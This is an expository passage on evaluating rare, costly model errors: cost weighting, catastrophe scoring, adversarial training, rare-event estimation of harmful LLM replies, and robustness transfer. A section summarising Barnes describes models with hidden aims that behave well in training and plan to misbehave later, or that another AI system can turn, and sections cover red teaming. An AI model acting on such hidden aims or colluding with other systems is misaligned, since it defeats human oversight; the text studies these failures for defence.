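Even when the costs of errors are known, training a model without them and adjusting its probabilities afterwards can work better than including them in the training loss. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found this in both of their applications, chest X-rays and everyday photographs.

For the X-rays, they took 91,324 images from a public collection, each labelled with one disease or with no finding. They trained a standard image network in two ways. In weighted training, an error on an image of the chosen disease, such as pneumonia, counted 99 times as much as an error on any other. In the alternative, all errors counted equally during training. The researchers then multiplied the model's probability $q_y$ for each class by that class's weight $w_y$, and rescaled the results to add up to 1:

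$$p_y = \frac{w_y\,q_y}{\sum_{k} w_k\,q_k}.$$

If the model gives pneumonia a probability of 2%, the adjusted figure is about 67%. A probability of 1% becomes exactly 50%, so when there are two classes, choosing the one with the higher adjusted figure is the same as using the 1% threshold.

They trained each model five times and scored both approaches on new images, always using the weighted loss. They did the same with two sets of photographs, putting the extra weight on the hardest class in each.

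| Class with extra weight | Loss after weighted training | Loss after unweighted training and adjustment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

In every row except infiltration, the worst of the five unweighted runs beat the best of the five weighted ones. But the adjustment was essential. For pneumonia, the unweighted model did worse than the weighted one when the researchers didn't adjust the unweighted model's probabilities.

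Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating a training loss's effect on how the model learns to tell cases apart from its effect on which answer the model then chooses. A weight of 99 leads to the right choices, but it also pushes the best output for pneumonia close to 100% unless the true chance of pneumonia is very low. The best output is 96% when the true chance is 20%, and 99% when it is 60%. Because these outputs are so close, training does less to distinguish the two cases. Increasing all the weights together wouldn't help, because developers would normally reduce the size of the training steps to compensate. The researchers note that weighting strengthens learning at extreme probabilities and might therefore work better on tasks where the early learning is easy.

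Elkan gave similar advice in 2001, recommending that developers train on the data as they are and use the costs to make decisions. Developers often made a model more cautious by changing the mix of its training examples. To lower the threshold from 50% to 1%, his formula requires them to keep only one in 99 of the examples without an emergency. He argued that changing the mix had little effect on the classifiers produced by the standard methods he examined. Autor and colleagues go further, since weighted training did harm in their experiments.

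*Misaligned by Design* is a working paper that had not been peer-reviewed when the National Bureau of Economic Research issued it. The model's final decisions also improved less than its probabilities. On a score that gives extra credit for correctly identifying the chosen disease, the adjusted model got 0.309 for pneumonia against 0.292, but there was no difference on average for an enlarged heart or infiltration. Three of the researchers had earlier found only small effects when a model had to distinguish pneumonia from everything else, so an assistant with two kinds of advice might gain little.

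The paper also leaves out robustness to changes in the inputs, so it doesn't refute Zhang and Evans, who put the costs only in the robustness term and left the ordinary cross-entropy unweighted. It does suggest a comparison they didn't make, which is to take the network trained to resist all errors equally and raise its score for 4 relative to 9. That alone would have made 4s harder to misread as 9s. More 9s would have been read as 4s, but that error had no cost in their test. Without this comparison, it is hard to know how much of the improvement required new training.

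The objection is about how to train a model, and doesn't affect which errors a test should count. Autor and colleagues used the 99-to-1 weights to score every model, including those trained without them. A developer who follows their advice needs the costs later, when setting the threshold, and can change them without retraining, which is useful if two clinics disagree about the cost of a needless visit. A tester should run perturbed inputs through the complete system, including the adjustment, because even a small change, such as from 1.2% to 0.8%, can cross the 1% threshold.

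### When the same error costs people different amounts

A cost matrix normally has one entry for each pair of correct and wrong outputs. As Perello Nieto, in *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making*, points out, this assumes that the cost doesn't depend on the individual case. Elkan describes a bank for which it does. Refusing a fraudulent card payment is worth \$20 to the bank, and refusing a genuine one loses it \$20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a genuine payment of $x$ dollars earns $0.02x$, while approving a fraudulent one loses the full $x$. The bank should refuse when the probability of fraud is at least

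$$\frac{20+0.02x}{40+1.02x}.$$

| Size of payment | Refuse if the chance of fraud is at least | Effect of a fall in the estimate from 10% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| \$20 | 34% | Approves both times |
| \$300 | 7.5% | Refuses, then approves |
| \$1,000 | 3.8% | Refuses both times |
| \$10,000 | 2.1% | Refuses both times |

The same perturbation therefore matters for a \$300 payment but not for a much smaller or larger one. A test that used the average payment for every customer would misidentify which decisions the perturbation reverses.

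The costs of error also differ between patients. Suppose a missed emergency costs 99 for someone whose family would notice them getting worse, and 999 for someone who lives alone. If a needless visit costs 1, their thresholds are 1% and 0.1%. At a 0.5% chance of an emergency, the person who lives alone should be seen and the other can stay at home. A needless visit might cost 10 for a patient on an island who would lose a day to the ferry. If that patient's family would notice them getting worse, their threshold would be about 9%.

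A class-level cost matrix has to use average costs. If one patient in ten lives alone, the average cost of a missed emergency is 189 and the threshold is about 0.53%, so everyone with a 0.5% chance of an emergency would be advised to stay at home. This is right for most of them, but it adds an expected cost of 4 for each one who lives alone.

This also affects which perturbations preserve meaning. If a rewording drops "I live alone", the symptoms and the chance of an emergency stay the same, but the best advice for a 0.5% risk changes from a visit to staying at home. A physician who compared only the likely diagnosis would wrongly treat the two messages as equivalent. Testers should therefore ask physicians for their advice as well as their diagnosis.

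*How to deal with the case when one class is rare* (Elkan, 2001), a note on Elkan's work with Bianca Zadrozny, describes a setting with costs that vary between cases. Neither the probabilities nor the costs are known for new cases, so a model has to estimate both. A perturbation can then cause an error by changing either estimate. Autor and colleagues say their adjustment could use costs that vary between cases, but they tested only class weights.

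Someone also has to decide which differences between patients the cost matrix may include. A needless visit may cost a surgeon far more in lost earnings than it costs a pensioner. If the matrix included those earnings, the assistant would need stronger evidence of an emergency before advising the surgeon to come in. Many clinics would probably reject that, even if the figures were accurate, but they might still want to include whether a patient lives alone.

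### Advice without fixed classes

All the methods above need a list of possible outputs. A language model that answers a patient may recommend a painkiller, give a dose, suggest seeing a pharmacist and describe symptoms that require an ambulance. If a reply can include or leave out each of ten such items, there are 1,024 possible replies and more than a million pairs of correct and wrong replies, too many for anyone to assign a cost to each.

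Testers can sort the replies into a few classes, such as urgent care, a routine appointment and self-care, but this hides some serious errors. Two replies may both tell a patient with mild chest discomfort to rest at home, but only one says to call an ambulance if the pain spreads to an arm. Both count as self-care, so the matrix gives them the same cost. If rewording the patient's message makes the assistant leave out the warning, a test based on these classes won't detect the change.

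The computation in Xin and colleagues' method can grow with the square of the number of classes, but they expect this to matter little in practice because usually only a few errors are costly. Testers of free-text advice can similarly list the errors that would do the most harm, such as failing to tell someone to call an ambulance or recommending an overdose, and check every reply for each of them instead of comparing whole replies. They can assign each error a cost and, where the harm depends on the patient, ask a clinician to grade its severity in that case.

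A list of errors to check for contains only those that somebody expected. If a misspelled message led the assistant to suggest a hot bath for crushing chest pain, the reply might still pass every check because it included the warning to call an ambulance and gave no wrong doses. A clinician has to read some of the replies in full to find errors like this.

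## Rare errors with very high costs

A rare error can account for most of a system's expected cost and still be absent from nearly every test. Suppose clinics also use the triage assistant to draft dosing instructions, which they reuse for many patients. One draft in a million contains a fatal mistake, and its cost is 100,000 because a hundred patients may follow it before anyone notices. The mistake adds 0.1 to the expected cost of a draft, as much as informal descriptions of chest pain added per message in the earlier example. This average still matters, but a random sample of 10,000 drafts is too small to measure it. The sample has a 99% chance of containing no such mistake, which would make the measured cost zero. If it contained one, the measured cost would be 10, a hundred times too high.

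### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), calls a situation low-stakes if no handful of decisions matters much. Only average behaviour matters then, over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the model. They can tolerate mistakes in the meantime because further training will correct them. When stakes are high, a single decision can cause a catastrophe before developers can retrain the model.

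Christiano also gives a formal version. Let $h$ be the largest difference that one decision can make, $m$ the number of decisions the model makes before training on new data takes effect, and $n$ the total number of decisions. The goal is to lose no more in total, compared with a model that does what people want, than a constant multiple of

$$h\,m\sqrt{n}.$$

The loss per decision is then proportional to $hm/\sqrt{n}$, which shrinks as the system stays in use. If we ignore the constant and set $m$ to 100, the loss per decision after a million decisions is 0.1 when $h$ is 1 and 100 when $h$ is 1,000. In the second case, it takes a trillion decisions for the loss per decision to fall to 0.1. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind for some simple learning problems. Christiano expects, without proof, that something similar holds for neural networks.

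By this definition, the stakes depend on the situation as well as the model. A needless appointment is a low-stakes error, and a missed heart attack is a high-stakes one, at least for the patient. Retraining every week instead of every year lowers the stakes by reducing $m$. But low stakes don't guarantee safety, because many small decisions can add up to great harm if people don't understand what the system is doing. For example, an assistant that recommended antibiotics slightly too often might harm very few patients while helping resistant bacteria spread.

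### Scoring catastrophes separately

*Learning with Catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. In this framework, an AI system acts in a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the system observed and did. During training, a judge, such as a quality analyst, can say whether any transcript, real or invented, is catastrophic, but in real use there is no time to ask the judge.

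He scores the system on two numbers, the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs. A single average could hide a large difference in catastrophe risk. Suppose one assistant earns an average reward of 0.95 but causes a catastrophe in one episode in 10,000, while another earns 0.94 and causes a catastrophe in one episode in ten million. If a catastrophe counts as an episode with no reward, the first assistant has the higher average.

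The judge should call a transcript catastrophic only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that people could fairly expect it to handle them. For the triage assistant, this would include a hurried message about chest pain but probably not a string of random characters. Christiano also assumes that some way of acting never leads to a catastrophe. A commenter on the post called this a strong assumption, because if the judge looked only at outcomes, some situations would end badly whatever the system did. Some patients will die even after the best advice, so the judge has to assess the advice in light of what the patient wrote.

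If developers had unlimited access to the judge, they could search every possible situation before each episode and train the system, with a reward of −1, on any catastrophe they found. Christiano notes that this would work for a competent learner, but the search would be impossibly large. A more practical version uses a second model as an adversary, which plays the environment and tries to cause a catastrophe. The system starts a real episode only after the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row. He thought this approach had serious problems and wouldn't be enough on its own.

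### How many clean trials it takes

Random testing can't easily replace the search. If a model fails at rate $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test:

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is why a physician who found no mistakes among 300 reused labels could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% were wrong. The table shows how many error-free trials a tester needs if they tolerate an expected cost of 0.01 per message.

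| Cost of an error | Highest tolerable failure rate | Clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 20 | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

A physician who spent two minutes on each reply would need 10,000 hours to check 300,000 trials. Even a model that failed at half the tolerable rate would probably not pass, because it would have a 78% chance of at least one failure. After one failure, the tester would need about 474,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

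Testing regions separately can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose errors that cost 1,000 occur only in replies to informal messages about chest pain, which make up 0.5% of all messages. To keep the expected cost of these errors below 0.01 per message overall, the error rate on these messages has to be below 1 in 500. Showing this takes about 1,500 trials without an error. A random sample would need 300,000 messages to include about 1,500 of this kind, so the tester can skip the other 298,500 if they know where the costly errors occur.

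The trials also have to be independent. If the tester made 1,500 messages by rewording 15 originals a hundred times each, the assistant might handle all 15 well and still fail on a kind of heart attack that none of them described.

### What a search can and can't show

Random testing needs so many trials to find rare errors that testers of high-stakes systems often search for failures deliberately. One failure disproves a claim of perfect reliability, and developers can train on it or add a safeguard, but it doesn't show how often the model fails. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about red teaming, the practice of searching for inputs that produce harmful outputs. If a tester tries a million wordings and finds one that fails, it may be one that no patient will ever write. But an attacker who learns of a failure can repeat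 it.

A failed search is also hard to interpret. The bound of $3/n$ applies to random draws from the deployment distribution, so a million unsuccessful attempts by a search program don't prove that the failure rate is below 3 in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a search can find behaviour too rare to come up in practice, and that it can miss behaviour by looking in the wrong place or stopping too early.

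### Between the average and the worst case

Several summaries give bad cases more weight than an average does, without depending entirely on the single worst one. The worst of $k$ is the highest loss among $k$ randomly chosen versions of an input, and some health benchmarks report scores of this kind. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, comes from finance and is the average loss over the worst share of cases, such as the worst 1%. Probabilistic robustness, which Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed in 2022, requires the model to be right on all but a small share $\rho$ of the perturbations:

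$$\Pr_{t\sim P}\big[f(t(x))=y\big]\ge 1-\rho.$$

Suppose the triage assistant gives the right advice for 98% of the possible rewordings of a chest-pain message. For 1.5% it advises a routine appointment, which has a loss of 8, and for 0.5% it advises self-care. The table shows the results when the loss for advising self-care is 20, as before, and when it is 1,000.

| Summary | Self-care has a loss of 20 | Self-care has a loss of 1,000 |
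|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.22 | 5.12 |
| Worst of 20, on average | 3.8 | 97 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 4.4 | 102 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 14 | 504 |
| Highest loss after leaving out the worst 1% | 8 | 8 |
| Highest loss after leaving out the worst 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | 20 | 1,000 |

The two rows that leave out the worst cases apply the idea behind probabilistic robustness to losses. They don't change when the loss for self-care becomes fifty times as large, because they don't depend on how bad the excluded cases are. This may be acceptable for needless appointments, but CVaR is a better choice for missed heart attacks. CVaR is harder to estimate, though, since the worst 1% of a sample of 1,000 rewordings is only ten cases. The worst of $k$ needs few trials, but its value depends on $k$.

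It also depends on whether the failures occur together. Consider a model that fails on 2% of all phrasings. If each phrasing fails independently, the chance of at least one failure in 20 phrasings of a question is

$$1-0.98^{20}\approx 33\%.$$

If the failures all fall on the same 2% of questions, which the model gets wrong in every phrasing, the chance is only 2%. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Taking the majority answer over several phrasings would nearly eliminate the first kind of failure but would not help with the second, which requires better model knowledge or a safeguard. A tester should therefore report both the average and the worst of $k$, and keep each question's results separate.

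### An early attempt to remove rare failures

Christiano also proposed an experiment to test adversarial training, in which developers search for a model's failures and train the model on them. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues ran the experiment at the research organization Redwood Research and described it in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which was not supposed to introduce any injury to a character. A second model, a classifier, scored each proposed sentence for injury and blocked those that scored too high. The researchers treated any injury that the classifier let through as a catastrophe.

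They first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples, mostly from fan fiction. Then they attacked it in three rounds and added the successful attacks to its training data, removing an equal number of the original examples each time.

| Round | Method | Training examples added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier missed | 1,492 |
| 2 | GPT-3 reworded these examples | 12,514 |
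| 3 | Contractors rewrote text with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements | 4,904 |

Training on these attacks made new ones harder to find. The average time per successful attack rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The remaining failures also tended to be less blatant, although this is based on one researcher's subjective ratings of ten examples for each classifier.

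The final classifier showed no measurable improvement on ordinary stories. It and the original classifier each missed two of the 2,447 injuries in a test set of 100,033 examples. Two misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test could easily have failed to detect a tenfold difference between the classifiers. Ziegler and colleagues therefore measured reliability by the time needed to find a failure and the share of earlier attacks that each classifier caught. But search time depends on who is searching. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found blatant injuries that the contractors had not found, partly because they tried different strategies.

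Much of the reliability came from a strict threshold. The final classifier blocked any sentence it scored above 0.18%. At this setting it rejected about a quarter of the harmless examples in the test set, yet people comparing filtered and unfiltered stories preferred the filtered ones almost half the time (49.4%). The filter barely affected quality because the story model could write another sentence to replace a rejected one. Ziegler and colleagues said that other tasks might not allow such strict thresholds with so little loss of quality.

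### Estimating rare failure rates

A search can help to estimate a failure rate if the tester knows how much more common it made each input. This is the idea behind importance sampling. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an input in ordinary use and $q(x)$ its probability in the test, the failure rate in ordinary use is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the model fails on }x\}\right].$$

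Suppose a confusing phrase occurs in one message in 100,000, and a tester puts it in half of 1,000 test messages. The phrase is then 50,000 times as common in the test as in ordinary messages, so each failure on a message with the phrase counts as 1/50,000 of a failure. If the model fails on 100 of these messages and on none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 2 in a million. Finding 100 such failures by random sampling would take about 50 million messages. This estimate is too low if the test leaves out other inputs on which the model fails.

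Wu and Hilton tested this approach on very small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They chose words or word fragments that a model produced on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 random inputs, and measured the true rates on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling gave the best estimates. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal values did worse, but still better than random sampling, which almost never produced the chosen output in that many runs.

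Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because it doesn't require an input on which the model fails. They gave the example of a model that calculates a cryptographic hash, a code scrambled so that finding an input that produces it is practically impossible. Estimating how often a particular code occurs is still easy, since all codes are about equally likely.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated from a small test set to a much larger number of queries. Because a model's responses to the same query vary, each query has its own probability of producing a harmful response. The researchers estimated these probabilities and studied how the highest one, $p_{\max}$, grew with the number of queries $n$. They found that $-\ln(-\ln p_{\max})$ rises roughly linearly with $\ln n$, and they fitted a line to the ten highest estimates from the test set. For example, if the worst query in 100 fails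 once in 10,000 attempts and the worst in 1,000 fails once in 1,000, extending the line gives a failure rate of about 2% for the worst in 100,000.

The forecasts were tested on requests to several Claude models for dangerous chemical and biological information. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. An underestimate may persuade a developer to release an unsafe model. The forecasts assume that later queries resemble the test queries, and they can be sensitive to which ten queries happen to score highest.

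Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries whose chance of a harmful response exceeds a threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful response across all queries. The second can be high even when the first is low. If each of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful response, no single query looks dangerous, but the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%. For this reason, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect events nobody saw during development to become prominent in use.

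Rewording a request can greatly change a small probability of a harmful reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways each, without trying to evade safeguards. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst rewording. Comparing one reply per wording would miss many such changes. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of requests when they produced only their most likely reply. After 10,000 replies per request, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

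To estimate these probabilities, Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the model's replies instead of its inputs, which required 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. On two small models, Yang and colleagues reported an average efficiency gain of more than 800 times for some events rarer than one in ten million. On the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates fell within, on average, a factor of about 16 of the true probability. If the tolerable rate were one in 100,000, this would be accurate enough for an estimate of one in ten million, but not for an estimate of one in 200,000.

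Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate rare failure rates without changing the model. Their program pauses the model partway through writing many replies, copies those that seem to be heading towards a failure, and drops some of the others. It weights each reply so that the estimate is correct on average. They note that direct sampling may take about a million replies to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000.

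The best method for estimating how often a rare error occurs can depend on how much worse underestimates are than overestimates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared a new method with one of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods. The new method did better on two of three small models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The older one could do better when underestimates counted much more, because it tended to estimate too high. A developer might therefore prefer the older method when deciding whether to release a medical assistant, and the new one when deciding which of many minor faults to investigate.

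All these methods need a reliable way to recognize a failure. If the true failure rate is one in 100,000 and an automatic judge wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000, a direct test of 300,000 replies will produce about 30 false alarms and three real failures. A physician could check the 33 flagged replies in about an hour, but wouldn't see any failures that the judge had missed. Many of these methods also need access to the model's internals, which a clinic may not have if it buys its assistant from another company.

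### How much usefulness to give up

Some people object that worst-case requirements are impossible to meet, or that a system can meet them only by becoming useless. For example, an assistant that sends every patient to hospital will never tell someone with an emergency to stay at home, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to go. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that current techniques might be unable to prevent every catastrophic failure.

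This is a good objection to demanding zero failures however much usefulness is lost. It is weaker against a limit based on costs, because the costs determine how much usefulness is worth giving up. Suppose a filter can send some messages about chest pain to a nurse instead of the assistant. As before, the nurse makes no mistakes and costs 5 per message. In this fictional example, stricter settings prevent more errors but block more messages that the assistant would have answered correctly. The last three columns give the total cost per message for different costs of an error.

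| Filter | Messages blocked | Errors, as a share of all messages | Error costs 50 | Error costs 1,000 | Error costs 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4% | 2 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Lenient | 10% | 0.5% | 0.75 | 5.5 | 500.5 |
| Strict | 40% | 0.05% | 2.03 | 2.5 | 52 |
| Very strict | 90% | 0.01% | 4.51 | 4.6 | 14.5 |
| Block everything | 100% | 0% | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The lenient filter is best if an error costs 50, and the strict one is best if it costs 1,000. If it costs 100,000, the assistant shouldn't answer messages about chest pain at all, but it could still answer questions about opening hours, where an error does little harm.

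A clinic has to choose a setting even if it refuses to say how many needless appointments would be as bad as one missed heart attack. With these figures, the strict filter is the best choice only if that number is between about 330 and 6,000.

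## Whether harmless failures predict harmful ones

A tester who prioritizes the regions where errors do the most harm would skip the random characters in the earlier example, because even a model that failed on every such string would do almost no harm. That could be a mistake if those failures had the same cause as serious errors elsewhere. Suppose the triage assistant learned from messages in which call handlers typed up the emergencies, always in full sentences, and patients typed everything else. It might come to treat tidy punctuation as a sign of an emergency. A carefully punctuated question about hay fever would then lead to a needless but mostly harmless appointment. But the same fault would make the assistant underrate a heart attack that a patient described in a hurry, and a tester who ignored the hay fever error would miss evidence of that fault.

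### Four reasons to train on failures

The LessWrong forum post *Some thoughts on why adversarial training might be useful* (Barnes, 2021) lists four faults that might lead developers to use adversarial training. Whether the failures need to be harmful depends on the fault.

| Fault in the model | Example | Failures worth finding |
|---|---|---|
| It relies on a misleading cue | An image classifier responds to fine noise that happens to accompany the right label | Any in which the cue and the right answer come apart |
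| It has a hidden aim | A model performs well in training because this serves its aim, and plans to misbehave when that would pay | Any that reveals the aim |
| Certain inputs can turn it | Messages from another AI system make a well-behaved model start helping that system | The most harmful |
| It is sometimes incompetent | A self-driving car crashes because it fails to recognize an oncoming car | The most harmful |

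To expose a model's hidden aim, developers could try to convince the model that it is in a real situation where misbehaving would serve that aim, when it is actually in a test. Misbehavior in the test would harm nobody. Barnes suggests that developers might then train the deception away. That would work only if the training also changed what the model does in situations unlike the test.

It can be hard to tell whether a model failed because it lacks an ability or because a cue misled it. A car that fails to recognize oncoming traffic in low sun may also fail to recognize parked cars, which are much safer to test with. Searching for the most harmful failures makes the most sense when finding one gap in a model's ability reveals little about the others.

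A single failure may also have several explanations. Barnes imagines a model that doesn't count a gunshot wound as an injury. It may not know that people who are shot at get hit by bullets. It may know this but have learned from its training data that only injuries from swords and knives count. Or it may understand what the developers want and be pursuing another goal. These explanations predict different failures elsewhere. If the model has learned that only blades count, for example, it should also miss burns and injuries from falls.

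A commenter on the post asked whether developers could sometimes use a different loss function instead of adversarial training. Weighting errors by the harm they cause would suit a model that is merely incompetent, but it would be a poor way to correct a model's reliance on a misleading cue, because it gives the least weight to the least harmful errors, which might reveal that reliance.

### What a cheap test is worth

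The objection to ranking by cost holds only if harmless and harmful failures share a cause. Suppose the developers think there is a 20% chance that their assistant has the punctuation fault. It gets 2% of informal chest-pain messages wrong with the fault and 0.1% without it. If each error costs 1,000, letting the assistant answer costs an average of 20 per message with the fault and 1 without it, so the expected cost is 4.8. Using the nurse costs 5 per message, so without further evidence the developers would let the assistant answer.

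They then test how punctuation affects answers to questions about hay fever. An assistant with the fault fails this test 90% of the time, and one without it fails 30% of the time for other reasons. The table compares this test with one whose failures are unrelated to the fault.

| | Shared cause | Unrelated causes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the fault after a failed test | 43% | 20% |
| Chance of the fault after a passed test | 3% | 20% |
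| Best choice after a failed test | Nurse | Assistant |
| Best choice after a passed test | Assistant | Assistant |
| Expected cost per chest-pain message | 3.1 | 4.8 |

When the failures share a cause, the hay fever test lowers the expected cost by 1.7 per chest-pain message, even though every error in the test is trivial. If the developers thought shared and unrelated causes were equally likely, the expected cost would be 4.0 and the test would save about half as much. A region's ceiling, its frequency multiplied by the cost of an error, does not include this benefit.

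Fixing a fault requires a stronger link between harmless and harmful failures than detecting one does. If the developers trained the assistant on more hay fever questions, it might learn to ignore punctuation only in questions about hay fever.

### Defences that did not carry over

Gilmer and colleagues tested a well-known defence for classifiers of handwritten digits. The network had been trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and as of 2018 nobody had broken it within that limit. The researchers altered only background pixels, those more than two pixels away from any bright part of the digit, so a person could still read it. The network had 0% robustness to this attack. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, typically after about six tries. These changes were much larger than 0.3, so they showed how little the original claim covered without disproving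 it.

Ford and colleagues' likely explanation is that the network learned to treat each pixel as either black or white. A black pixel that an attacker brightened to 0.3 would still count as black, but a background pixel that turned white would count as white. On images with pepper noise, which changes scattered pixels abruptly, the defended network was 27.5% accurate and an ordinary one 81.4%. When random distortions shifted the pixels around, the defended network was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one, at 93.2% against 89.5%.

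A defence can also make a model worse at handling other changes. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) trained networks on small colour photographs in several ways and tested them on 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. The table gives some of the accuracies, averaged over the five strengths.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training against attacks | Training with random noise | Training on varied changes |
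|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 70% | 82% | 92% | 81% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| Brightness | 95% | 87% | 92% | 96% |
| Contrast | 82% | 77% | 57% | 95% |
| Fog | 90% | 73% | 72% | 95% |
| All 15 corruptions | 77% | 81% | 83% | 86% |

Training against attacks raised average accuracy by four points but reduced accuracy in fog by 17 points. Ford and colleagues found that accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 76.6% to 44.2%. If these networks were steering cars, a developer who looked only at accuracy on noise and blur, or at the average, would have chosen one that was much more dangerous in fog.

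Yin and colleagues attributed the pattern to how quickly a corruption varies across the image. Noise changes sharply from one pixel to the next, while fog changes gradually. Training against attacks or with random noise made the networks rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns. This helped with corruptions that affected the detail but did harm with those that affected the broad patterns.

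The explanation suggested that training on noise that varies across the image as gradually as fog does would improve accuracy in fog. When Yin and colleagues tried this, accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suspect that networks can easily learn to ignore fine detail but not broad patterns, which carry most of the information in a photograph. Even a well-supported explanation of the cause that several failures share can therefore lead to a wrong prediction about how to fix them.

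Training on varied changes worked better. AutoAugment, in the last column of the table, applies a mixture of image transformations during training. Its designers had tuned it for accuracy on unaltered images, and Yin and colleagues removed the transformations that also appeared in the test. It still did better than ordinary training on all but one of the corruptions. In another experiment, they trained networks on all the corruptions except one and tested them on the one left out. This beat ordinary training for 12 of the 13 corruptions they could test this way. Accuracy on impulse noise rose from 54% to 90%, perhaps because the training included similar kinds of noise. Accuracy on fog rose by less than one percentage point.

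Deliberate attacks show the same unevenness. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested image classifiers against 32 attacks of five types, each at six or seven strengths. One type bent and stretched the image. Training against strong versions of it generally improved accuracy on strong distortions of this kind but reduced accuracy against every other type. The researchers point out that testing at a single strength would not have revealed this.

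### From artificial changes to natural ones

Most harmful inputs arise without anyone deliberately altering an image, so it matters whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to natural ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 classifiers in 213 test conditions. Its natural tests used unmodified photographs, such as a second test set collected in the same way as the standard one, pictures of objects in unusual settings, and neighbouring video frames.

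They first had to separate robustness from general ability. Suppose one model falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on new photographs, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both sets, but loses much more. Taori and colleagues therefore plotted the two accuracies for 78 models trained without any special defence and fitted a curve, $\beta$, that predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the standard ones. They defined a model's effective robustness as

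$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy on the standard set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ the accuracy on the new one. A model has positive effective robustness if it does better on the new photographs than its standard accuracy would suggest.

Robustness to artificial changes was a poor guide to effective robustness. On the second set of standard photographs, effective robustness had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. The main exception was video, where networks trained against attacks did 6.7 points better than expected on the hardest frames in one collection and 4.9 points better in another. But this training had also made them less accurate in general. Among networks with the same design, those trained against attacks were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the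 others on the hardest frames of the first collection.

Some individual corruptions, such as blur and changes in brightness, predicted natural robustness better than the averages did, but models trained on blur or brightness gained little on the new photographs. A tester might be able to compare models with such a test, but a developer who trained on it could raise the score without making the model more robust to natural changes. Artificial changes were more useful for recognizing sculptures, paintings and other renditions of objects. On these, one network trained against attacks did 22.7 points better than expected and was also more accurate than the same network without that training.

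Accuracy on the standard photographs was a much better predictor. Among the models without special defences, it explained nearly all the variation in accuracy on the second set and 95% of the variation on objects in unusual settings. This gives the objection some support, since error rates on ordinary photographs predict error rates on less ordinary ones. But these rates are averages, so they may not predict the few errors that do serious harm.

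### Typos, rewordings and extra details

Taori and colleagues note that Belinkov and Bisk reached a similar conclusion about text, where robustness to artificial changes to single words carried over poorly to natural changes. Golsefid provides some evidence for more recent language models from the altered school mathematics problems. The scores below are accuracies weighted towards problems whose text changed more.

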